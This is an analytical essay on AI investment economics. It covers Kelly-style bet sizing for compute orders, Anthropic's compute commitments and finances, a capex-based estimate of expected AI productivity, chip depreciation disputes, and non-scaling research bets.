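John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how much a gambler with an advantage should stake when he can bet again and again. To make his wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, he should stake the fraction

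*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*,

where *p* is his chance of winning and *b* is the profit on each dollar staked if he wins. At even odds *b* is 1, so a gambler who is 80 percent sure of winning should stake 0.8 − 0.2, or 60 percent of his wealth. Staking everything gives a higher average result, but the average comes from a few enormous winners. After ten rounds he would have only an 11 percent chance of not being broke. With the 60 percent stake he multiplies his money by 1.6 when he wins and by 0.4 when he loses, and in a typical run it grows by about 21 percent a round.

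The rule never recommends betting everything unless the win is certain, and it sets the bet as a share of wealth. In the data-centre example, building now gains 63.6 if demand is strong and loses 45.5 if it is weak, so *b* is 1.4. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a company should risk at most one seventh of its wealth. A company worth 318 or more can therefore take on the whole project, while one worth 100 with the same forecast should take on less than a third of it.

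The economist Paul Samuelson pointed out that Kelly's rule suits only people who care equally about every doubling of their wealth. Diversified shareholders would rather each company maximised its expected value, because they can absorb the failures. The rule fits better where the people in charge can't diversify, or where bankruptcy would end something they value apart from the money. Anthropic's founders, who control the company and want it at the frontier for safety reasons, plausibly meet both conditions. But the formula can't be relied on to give the right bet size for a lab that makes a few huge, dissimilar bets.

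Dario Amodei described the risk of ordering compute ahead of demand on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic had started the year with annualised revenue of about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring revenue to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To prepare, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or $5 trillion in all, well before it knew whether demand would materialise. If revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, against a compute bill of $1 trillion.

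Amodei was fairly sure about the technology but less sure how long after its arrival the trillions in revenue would follow. He thought the lag would likely be one or two years but could stretch to five. A lab can therefore be right about AI and still go bankrupt. Dwarkesh Patel objected that a competitor that bought a trillion dollars of compute a year would gain an advantage. Amodei conceded that it would gain some advantage, but replied that it might go bankrupt first. The two men could have agreed on every date and still disagreed about whether the advantage was worth the risk of bankruptcy.

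According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth. This implies that he expects demand to exceed the plan about nine times in ten. Treating Anthropic's orders as its central forecast would therefore make him seem far more sceptical than he is.

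Anthropic's caution raised its compute costs. Its target for the end of 2026 was $30 billion of annualised revenue, and Axios reports that it got there eight months early. It then had to find more compute quickly. In May it agreed to pay SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now also owns AI data centres, $1.25 billion a month (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). In the third quarter Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which it says costs "significantly more" than compute it orders years ahead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes most of the fall in its adjusted operating margin, from 19 to 15 percent, to these contracts.

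This fits poorly with Amodei's claim that a lab makes money when it underestimates demand. Anthropic had too little compute on long contracts, and its margin shrank. It also reported an operating loss of $567 million, but this includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Because it had waited, Anthropic paid a higher price for short-term compute. Waiting may still have been worthwhile, since the alternative was to risk the company.

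OpenAI has had a similar argument internally. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has privately questioned whether the company could pay for future compute contracts if revenue did not grow faster, according to reporting by The Information that Axios summarises.

### What Anthropic owes and what it could pay

Estimates of Anthropic's compute commitments vary widely, mainly because people count different contracts. *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, added up the dollar figures for seven suppliers in the October prospectus. Of the $637 billion total, about $431 billion was minimum spending or rent, and $206 billion was "up to" amounts or payable on delivery. The total left out optional capacity without a fixed commitment. Mowshowitz got roughly $800 billion from the same document. Most of the gap is probably capacity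 due to start between 2028 and 2031, which Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts at $125–150 billion.

Anthropic has since published its own total, which supersedes both. EconoTimes reports that the prospectus as amended on 10 November gives $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. Anthropic expects to incur $70.7 billion of this in the twelve months from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with almost all the rest falling between 2031 and 2045. The previous version gave a total of $895.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of that was for cancellable or conditional arrangements. Anthropic left out a further $150–175 billion of likely payments because they had no fixed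 dollar commitment.

The company can easily afford the next year. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan. In November it went public at $83 a share, selling about 956 million shares and raising about $79 billion before fees, while existing holders sold only 24 million (Anthropic, 2026). Together these sums are three times the coming year's compute commitments, before any revenue. Selling shares also suits a company that fears ruin, because it never has to pay shareholders back. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, puts its debt at only $6.2 billion, although a lease it can't cancel is just as dangerous as a loan.

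Paying for the years after that depends on growth. Anthropic's commitments through 2030 average about $106 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion equals an annual rate of $68 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* that compute cost the company 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter. To keep that ratio, Anthropic would need revenue to average about $183 billion a year through 2030, or 2.7 times the third-quarter rate. That target would be demanding for most companies, but it requires far less than tenfold growth every year. It is also consistent with Amodei's statement in February that a prudent lab would buy enough compute to support hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue rather than trillions.

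If revenue instead stayed at the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030. With its cash, its credit and the proceeds of the share sale, it would have roughly $514 billion. Compute would cost $452 billion. The remaining $62 billion would have to cover salaries and everything else for more than four years, and would probably run out. The company could therefore survive a few years of flat revenue, but not a decade.

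Anthropic's customers could make things worse much faster, because so many of them are free to leave. Axios found that corporate technology teams deliberately avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch, which leaves Anthropic with the risk of losing them.

Anthropic has some options too, most visibly in its deal with SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings. By October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December. But it can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March, and each ends 90 days after notice. If it left as early as possible, it would pay less than $19 billion from December onwards, which is less than a sixth of the $120.5 billion maximum.

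The exit clause alone doesn't show that Anthropic has doubts. To infer a company's beliefs from such a clause, we need to know who asked for it and who else can use it. Musk wrote in May that the deal's short term "was our request, not Anthropic's", and SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers for the capacity. Anthropic can leave if demand collapses, but SpaceX can also give notice. If AI booms, SpaceX can take back the chips or ask for more money just when Anthropic needs the chips most.

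In its own data-centre programme, Anthropic secures buildings and power early because they take the longest to arrange. It waits to commit to chips, which become outdated fastest, until it has a better idea of how much compute it will need.

### Which way each motive shifts an estimate

The table uses the earlier example of a data centre that costs 100 and will be worth 180 or 60. It shows how sure a company must be of strong demand before building now. The last row is for a company that follows Kelly's principle and can't build a smaller version.

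| The company's position | Lowest chance of strong demand at which it builds now |
|---|---|
| Now or never, with plenty of other wealth | 41.7% |
| Can wait a year at no cost | None: it waits even if certain |
| Can wait, but a rival would take four fifths of the gain | 48.1% |
| Now or never, and staying out costs 20 of its existing business | 23.3% |
| Now or never, and its total wealth is only 100 | 55.2% |

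An outsider who knows only the costs and payoffs would assume that every company needs a 41.7 percent chance of success before it bets. That outsider would underestimate how much a company believes in AI if the company can wait, since even a complete believer may hold off, or if it fears ruin, since a poorer company needs better odds. Racing removes the reason to wait, which brings the required chance back down to an ordinary level, and a threat to a company's existing business can push it far below that. So outsiders are likely to overestimate how much the big cloud companies believe in AI and to underestimate how much Apple and Anthropic do.

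Comparing companies in similar positions removes some of this bias. Amazon and Microsoft both have cloud businesses to defend and plenty of other income, so a difference between their budgets is better evidence of different beliefs than a difference between Amazon's and Apple's. Comparing a company with its own past is also useful, but only if its finances have stayed similar. Anthropic's commitments, revenue and access to capital all grew enormously during 2026. Kelly's rule implies that the company should have raised its stake even if Amodei's forecast had not changed.

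## What the total spending implies about expected growth

Adding up the spending of all the big builders avoids one problem with interpreting a single company's budget. A company may build to take customers from a rival, which does not make the market any larger. Wachter and Wachter make the fullest attempt so far to turn capital spending into a forecast, using the five hyperscalers' total. They estimate that AI must have become about 2.7 times more productive to make so much spending worthwhile, which would add roughly 5 percent to American GDP. Their paper also gives much larger growth figures, but these depend on assumptions about later breakthroughs that the spending can't confirm.

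### What the last dollar has to earn

The calculation starts by assuming that the last dollar invested just breaks even. The amount a dollar of capital must earn in a year to break even is called the *user cost of capital*. Suppose a company buys a server for $100 and could sell it for $75 a year later. After paying for electricity and staff, the company must earn $25 to make up for the lost value, plus $15 if its investors require a return of 15 percent. The user cost is $40, or 40 percent. The 25 percent loss of value and the 15 percent return are the paper's own rates for AI capital.

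Since each additional server earns less than the one before, the company stops buying when the next one would earn under 40 percent. Wachter and Wachter write the AI sector's output as *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3), where *K* is its capital and *z* its productivity. An extra dollar of capital then adds (1/3) × (*z*/*K*)^(2/3) to output, so companies stop at the point where

(1/3) × (*z*/*K*)^(2/3) = 0.40.

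Capital and productivity enter this equation only as a ratio. If productivity doubles, companies have to double their capital before the return on the last dollar falls back to 40 percent. The capital they want therefore rises in proportion to productivity, so an outsider can use the measured rise in capital to work out how much managers expect productivity to rise.

### Deriving the multiple

The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022 and about the same in 2023. Wachter and Wachter assume that each year's spending was just enough to replace capital that had worn out or become obsolete. If a quarter of the capital stock needs replacing each year, the stock was worth $155 billion/0.25, or $620 billion.

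For 2024 to 2027 they add two years of actual spending, the spring forecast for 2026 and their own estimate for 2027, which gives 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090 = $2,452 billion. Suppose productivity has risen by a factor *m*, so that the companies want *m* times as much capital. To keep things simple, the paper has them build all of it in the first year. They replace a quarter of the old stock and buy the extra capital, which together cost 0.25 + (*m* − 1) times the starting stock. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock, which comes to 0.75*m*. So

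2,452/620 = 0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75*m* = 1.75*m* − 0.75,

and *m* = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75, or about 2.7.

On these figures the companies spend about $1,405 billion on replacements and $1,047 billion on extra capital, so the estimate is sensitive to how fast the equipment loses value. It does not depend on the return investors require, as long as that return is constant. Most of the buying comes late in the period, so more of the equipment will still be in use at the end of 2027 than the formula implies. Applying the 25 percent loss year by year to the actual amounts gives a final stock of $2,162 billion, 3.5 times the starting one. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their shortcut makes the estimate too low.

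### From the multiple to growth

In the paper's model, the AI sector produced about 3.1 percent of the economy's output before the boom. Multiplying the sector's output by 2.7 adds a little over 5 percent to GDP.

The calculation gives the same result in dollars. The extra $1,047 billion of capital must earn 40 percent, or $419 billion a year. Wachter and Wachter assume that a third of the sector's output goes to the owners of capital, so output must rise by three times that amount, about $1.26 trillion. The one-third share is a common assumption for a whole economy, but a data-centre business spends much more on machines than on people. If the owners of capital received two thirds of the output, the same spending would imply half as much growth.

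The growth figure is less sensitive than the multiple to how much of the 2022 spending was for AI. Some of that year's $155 billion went on warehouses and offices. If half of it had nothing to do with AI, and the companies kept spending that same amount every year, the multiple would rise from 2.7 to 4.4. The growth figure would stay the same, because the extra AI capital would still be $1,047 billion.

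Wachter and Wachter then allow for more productivity jumps of the same size. They assume a 50 percent chance of a jump in 2029 and the same chance in 2030, which produces three scenarios.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Assigned odds | GDP added by AI | Average per year, 2024–2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 2.8% | 19.0% |
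| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 8.3% | 38.7% |

This growth is in addition to any growth in the rest of the economy. The top scenario is about 40 percent in the paper's introduction but 58 percent in its abstract and detailed results. The 58 percent figure assumes that companies have finished adjusting their capital, so after a jump in 2030, some of the growth would probably come later.

Weighted by their odds, the three scenarios average 26 percent, and more than half of that comes from the top one. Wachter and Wachter assumed these odds rather than inferring them from anything the companies did. They chose a 50 percent chance of a jump in each year because it represents the greatest uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and because forecasts of transformative AI vary so widely. In their model, the companies don't anticipate the later jumps when they invest between 2024 and 2027. If the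 chance of a jump in each year is 20 percent instead, the average falls to 12 percent. The capex itself therefore supports only the moderate scenario's 5 percent, and the rest of the average depends on the assumed odds.

The total spending implies far less growth than some executives predict. Wachter and Wachter interpret Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. This would take about three further jumps, one more than in the singularity scenario. A company could justify its share of the $2.5 trillion without expecting that much growth.

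Later spending should help tell the scenarios apart. Once the companies have built the capital they want, they only need to replace it, which would cost $441 billion a year in the moderate scenario and $1,186 billion in the transformative one. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model in which AI capex reaches about $1.6 trillion in 2031. The model covers a different set of companies, but spending on that scale would be hard to reconcile with a single jump.

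### The same calculation for each company

Wachter and Wachter also calculate a multiple for each company separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor. The fourth column below shows their results, and the last column shows what the same formula would give if every company had started from the average 2022 capex of $31 billion. Dollar figures are in billions.

| | Capex in 2022 | Investment, 2024–2027 | Multiple | Multiple from an equal start |
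|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 | 1.3 |

The formula compares each company's recent spending with its spending in 2022, when Oracle was a small cloud company and Amazon was already the largest spender of the five. The gap between their multiples therefore doesn't show that Oracle's managers expect three times as big a jump as Amazon's. If all five companies had started from the same level, Amazon would have the highest multiple instead of the lowest, and Oracle would have the lowest. Oracle's multiple is also sensitive to rounding, since using its actual 2022 capex of $4.5 billion instead of $5 billion raises it to 6.7.

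Amazon's multiple is low partly because its spending includes warehouses. If half of its 2022 spending went on things other than AI and stayed at the same level, the multiple for the rest would be 3.0, close to Alphabet's. Oracle could justify a huge increase in spending by expecting to win a modest share of a market that other companies already served.

Meta and Alphabet are the best pair to compare because both spent $31 billion in 2022, so a smaller starting point can't explain why Alphabet's spending has grown by a higher multiple. But Alphabet rents out computing power and sells its own chips, while Meta builds mainly for itself, so the gap may only show that Alphabet has more ways to make money from a data centre.

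### Testing the assumptions

Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figure, which makes up 44 percent of the total investment. For Oracle, they multiplied the company's revenue target for the year to May 2027 by its recent ratio of capex to revenue to get about $68 billion. Oracle later issued capex guidance of $90–95 billion, although its own net outlay should be close to the $68 billion estimate.

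Large errors in this estimate would not change the multiple much. If the five companies spent the same amount in 2027 as they are forecast to spend in 2026, the multiple would be 2.4. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that capex at nine American and Chinese companies will grow by 60 percent in 2027. The same growth at the five American companies would make the multiple 2.8.

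A more serious problem is that managers may all be wrong. The calculation can at best recover the productivity jump they believe in, and Wachter and Wachter say that the jump may not have happened. They mention the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies built far more than customers needed, and note that races tend to produce too much investment even when nobody misjudges the technology. They also list reasons managers might invest too little, such as aversion to risk or a wish to protect a monopoly.

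The five budgets are not independent forecasts of growth, because some of them depend on demand from the same AI labs. The paper's 2027 estimate for Amazon relies partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to use several gigawatts of Amazon's chips, and its estimate for Microsoft relies partly on OpenAI's demand. If those two labs have overestimated their own growth, several hyperscalers will have built too much for the same reason.

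Companies can also profit from AI without adding much to economic growth. If Meta uses AI to win advertising from a television network, its data centres may pay for themselves while total output barely changes. The same is true when a business shuts down its own servers and rents Amazon's. The model holds the rest of the economy's output constant, so all of the AI sector's gains count as growth.

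Rising prices also make spending a weaker guide to expected growth. Meta attributed a $10 billion increase in its 2026 capex guidance mainly to higher component prices, so part of the rise in capex buys no extra computing power. Wachter and Wachter do not account for inflation, which they estimate at 8–12 percent over the period.

Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it. They worry more about thinly profitable application companies and speculative data-centre projects than about the largest infrastructure companies. This fits the evidence on capital spending reasonably well, because managers can be right about a large jump in productivity even if some of them overspend.

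### How long AI chips last

The starting stock of $620 billion depends on capital losing a quarter of its value each year, but the true rate is disputed. Each company estimates the *useful life* over which it depreciates its servers. According to Wachter and Wachter, large technology companies usually assumed three or four years before 2022. Microsoft and Alphabet then moved from four years to six, which cut Alphabet's depreciation by $3.9 billion in 2023. Meta went from four years to 5.5 in three steps. Amazon went from three years to six between 2020 and 2024, but in 2025 it cut the assumed life of some equipment back to five because AI technology was advancing so quickly. Microsoft also lengthened the lives it assumes for its data centres, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026).

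Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the American housing crash of 2008, thinks these useful lives are much too long. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports that he called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimates that companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His main argument is that Nvidia releases better chips every 12 to 18 months. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* says he expected chips to be obsolete in two or three years.

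Defenders of longer chip lives reply that a chip can move to easier work as it ages. SiliconANGLE describes a six-year life in which a chip trains models for two years, answers users' requests for two more and then runs jobs that aren't urgent. The rental market supports this argument so far. Duprey quotes the head of Silicon Data, which tracks rental prices, as saying that rents for some older chips have risen. But like Oracle's contract renewals, these rents reflect a shortage, which Nvidia expects to last until at least early 2028.

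Resale prices for at least one chip have fallen at close to the rate Wachter and Wachter use. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) collected eBay prices for Nvidia's A100, released in May 2020, and found that it had lost 84.2 percent of its original price by March 2026, or about 27 percent a year. A company that bought an A100 at its release and deducted the cost evenly over six years would have written off 97 percent of it by then, so the chip was worth more than the company's accounts showed. An older chip, the V100, had lost 99.4 percent in just under eight years.

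These prices may be a poor guide to the chips that companies are now buying in far larger numbers. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that a buyer of used AI chips also needs power, cooling and expertise, so most likely buyers are the same companies that would be selling. It concludes that resale prices won't support lives of five or six years. It also predicted that Nvidia's H100 would become uneconomic in data centres short of power once the next generation, Blackwell, was widely available. The firm rents of 2026 count against that prediction, although a glut of chips could still prove it right.

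Changing the assumed life of a chip moves reported profit from one year to another without changing the cash a company has spent. A break-even calculation depends instead on how long the chips actually earn money. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds the companies' estimates reasonable and is more concerned that American rules don't require them to depreciate the parts of an asset separately. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, notes that an old chip that still works doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment was worthwhile.

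AI models lose value much faster than chips. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that developers typically announce a model version's retirement after 11 months, by which time its share has fallen to about a fortieth of its peak. A 25 percent depreciation rate would therefore be far too low for a lab that invests mainly in developing models.

### The profit required each year

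The building and its power supply make up about a third of an AI data centre's cost, according to estimates by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that Wachter and Wachter use in an appendix. If the building and power supply last 20 years and the equipment lasts five, the data centre loses about 15 percent of its value a year. If the equipment lasts only three years, as Burry might expect, it loses about 24 percent. The paper's main depreciation rate of 25 percent is therefore close to Burry's view, while 15 percent is closer to the companies' own.

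The table applies both rates to the same spending, keeping investors' required return at 15 percent. Profit here means profit before depreciation.

| | Equipment lasts about three years (25% loss a year) | Equipment lasts five years (15% loss a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital before the boom | $620 billion | $1,033 billion |
| Productivity multiple, by the paper's formula | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Capital at the end of 2027, year by year | $2,162 billion | $2,685 billion |
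| User cost | 40% | 30% |
| Profit required each year | $865 billion | $806 billion |
| Part of it that covers lost value | $541 billion | $403 billion |

The required profit hardly changes if chips last longer. Each dollar of equipment needs to earn less, but more of the equipment survives, and investors want a return on all of it. The companies are still better off with longer-lasting chips, because they have more computing power and spend $138 billion a year less on keeping it up to date.

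The main risk is misjudging how long the equipment will last. A company that expected equipment to lose 15 percent of its value a year would buy it if it earned 30 percent a year, for a return of 15 percent. If the equipment actually lost 25 percent a year, investors would get a return of 5 percent.

Current AI revenue is well short of these sums. Blockworks cites an estimate by the technology analyst Azeem Azhar that AI computing brought in $25 billion worldwide, excluding China, in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. At the 25 percent depreciation rate, covering that depreciation and earning a 15 percent return would take about $34 billion a quarter after running costs. The comparison is a little unfair, since much of the equipment was new and the table's total includes older businesses such as search and shopping, but it does show that the companies are counting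 on a great deal of growth.

### Acemoglu's low estimate and Cahn's high bar

The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is far smaller. According to Wachter and Wachter, he expects AI to raise total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by about 0.7 percent over ten years. He estimates how many work tasks AI can do profitably and how much it saves on each. For example, if AI cut costs by 15 percent on 5 percent of all work, productivity would rise by 0.75 percent.

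Comparing 0.7 percent with 5.4 percent exaggerates the disagreement, because the larger number includes the output of all the new data centres. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a 2.7-fold jump with capital held fixed raises the AI sector's output by 93 percent, or 2.9 percent of GDP. That is still four times Acemoglu's figure, and it arrives sooner. Part of the gap comes from the methods. Estimates based on existing tasks tend to miss new products and later improvements in AI, while estimates based on capex include managers' mistakes and profits taken from other companies.

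At the other extreme, David Cahn argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025) that the data centres proposed for the coming decade would pay off only with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Companies were then talking about data centres that would draw 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were mainly trying to get customers to use existing AI, while Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were committing fully to the build-out. The spending doesn't follow that division closely, since Microsoft's multiple is well above Meta's, and Amazon spent more than any of the other four hyperscalers in 2025.

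When Cahn wrote, Anthropic's annualised revenue was a little over $5 billion. By the third quarter of 2026 it was $68 billion, so sales of AI that doesn't meet his standard have grown much faster than his argument allowed for.

His claim also depends heavily on what a gigawatt costs. At $12.5 billion each, the figure Wachter and Wachter use, their moderate scenario would justify 141 gigawatts and their transformative one 380, so building 250 would require only one more jump in AI of the size companies believe they have already seen. At Van Nieuwerburgh's higher estimate of $40 billion, the same scenarios would justify about 44 and 119 gigawatts, and a plan for 250 would make sense only if AI made close to two more such jumps.

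## Disagreement over scaling: more computing power or new methods

Capital spending suggests that managers expect AI to become much more productive, but it doesn't show what they think will cause the improvement. The frontier labs expect much of it to come from training and running models with more computing power. Several well-known researchers disagree and have started companies to try other methods. Investors have put about $6.4 billion into five start-ups with rival approaches, less than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent on capital spending projects in three days of the third quarter of 2026.

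### Five claims about scaling

People who argue over whether "scaling works" may have any of these claims in mind:

- More training compute still improves models.
- The improvements reach the abilities that matter.
- They are worth what they cost.
- No cheaper method will overtake them before the money comes back.
- Electricity and chips will not run out first.

The first claim can be true while the third is false. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues measured how a language model's *loss*, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls as training compute grows. They found that loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Loss keeps falling on this curve, but each further 11 percent reduction needs ten times as much compute as the last.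 The equation doesn't predict what a model with 11 percent less loss can do, or what anyone would pay for it.

### The labs and their landlords

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Dario Amodei said he still believed, as he had written in 2017, that compute, data and a few other basic ingredients matter far more than clever techniques. He thought *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely, was improving with scale much as earlier forms of training had. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, also calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", though it counts new algorithms and data as important too.

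A frontier lab with long compute contracts needs all five claims to hold at least until it earns its money back. Anthropic's commitments of $900.9 billion make sense only if its models keep getting better at things customers will pay for and nobody else can soon sell the same thing for much less.

Hyperscalers' bets depend on fewer conditions. If models stopped improving but businesses kept adopting existing ones, Amazon could still fill its data centres. An electricity shortage would even help Amazon at first, because it could charge more for capacity it had already built.

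### World models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. He considers large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). AMI Labs says on its website that "real intelligence does not start in language" but in the world. It wants to build systems that predict the consequences of their actions and use those predictions to plan, for customers in fields such as industrial control, robotics and healthcare.

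Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion in March, when it was less than three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Greycroft, one of the lead investors, says in *Investing in AMI* that it invested because data from sensors is continuous and noisy, and a system that works in a changing environment needs memory and a grasp of cause and effect.

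Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* describes AMI's models as learning abstract representations of a scene. This should spare them from predicting details that don't matter, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. The best-known evidence comes from V-JEPA 2, a model that LeCun's group built at Meta. Noqta's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI Labs With $1.03 Billion Seed Round* credits it with planning robot actions after just 62 hours of training data. That figure covers only robot video, and the model also trained on more than a million hours of internet video. V-JEPA 2 is therefore evidence for a different kind of data and a different training goal, but much weaker evidence that such models can do without scale.

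World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, raised $1 billion in February 2026 and is closer to selling products, mainly tools that generate three-dimensional scenes. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Li writes that language models learn the statistical structure of text, whereas world models learn that of space and time, including how light falls on a surface and how objects respond to force. Li is less critical of language models than LeCun is, since her argument requires only that they lack something useful.

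Smaller companies have followed. Odyssey raised $310 million in June at a valuation of $1.45 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). By September, former Google DeepMind researchers were in talks to raise up to $700 million for a start-up called Emulate (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Some of the founders were language-model researchers until recently. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who was in his eighth year of studying language models when he began to feel he was hitting a dead end.

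Outsiders have had little chance to check how well this work is going. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article from September, singles out AMI for its secrecy. Investors may have seen results that the public hasn't, but AMI was too young in March to have had many, so the funding mostly shows confidence in the founders.

### New ways of learning

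David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI trained on human data is running into the limits of that data, and that agents should learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Silver then left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed.

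The method depends on having a reliable reward. A game has a winner and a computer program passes or fails its tests, but a business strategy is much harder to score, and its results may take years. Silver and Sutton think agents can draw rewards from measurements of the world, such as a heart rate or an exam result. If they are right, the approach could use a great deal of compute, because an agent can generate experience for as long as someone pays to run it.

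Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, mainly because today's models generalise far worse than people do. He said they need many more examples and still fail in situations a person would find easy.

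By then the company had raised $3 billion and had no product to sell. Sutskever thought this money would support more research relative to the big labs than it seemed to, because they use so much of their compute to serve customers. His bet depends on an idea that he has not described publicly and that may not exist. It also requires that the next billion dollars be better spent on developing that idea than on scaling, even if scaling still works.

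### Efficiency and the Chinese labs

The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training of its V3 model took 2.8 million hours of Nvidia chip time, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Much of the saving came from a *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. V3 has 671 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, but uses only 37 billion at a time. The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and failed experiments, a fact many people overlooked when Nvidia's share price plunged the following month.

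DeepSeek's efficiency is partly a response to a shortage of advanced chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that American bans on exporting those chips were the problem, and that money never had been. Those limits still hold. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

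Chinese companies' work on efficiency doesn't show that they doubt scaling, since a company that can't buy all the chips it wants will work hard on efficiency either way. In their 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek's researchers attributed gaps in the model's knowledge to having used less training compute than the leading labs, and said they planned to use more. Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

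### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX is betting on running AI in orbit on solar power. When the company took over xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. Solar panels in a suitable orbit get sunlight almost all the time, and there is no wait for a grid connection. SpaceX has asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites for this purpose.

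Musk assumed 100 kilowatts of computing for each tonne of satellite, so a gigawatt would need 10,000 tonnes. Launching that would cost $15 billion at $1,500 a kilogram, or $2 billion at $200 a kilogram. A one-gigawatt AI data centre on the ground takes about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The company must buy the chips either way, so if the building and power supply make up about a third of the upfront cost, going to orbit saves at most $13 billion plus the running costs. At $1,500 a kilogram, the launch alone would cost more than that $13 billion, and SpaceX would still have to pay for the satellites. At $200 a kilogram, there is room for a profit if the satellites are cheap and last long enough without repairs.

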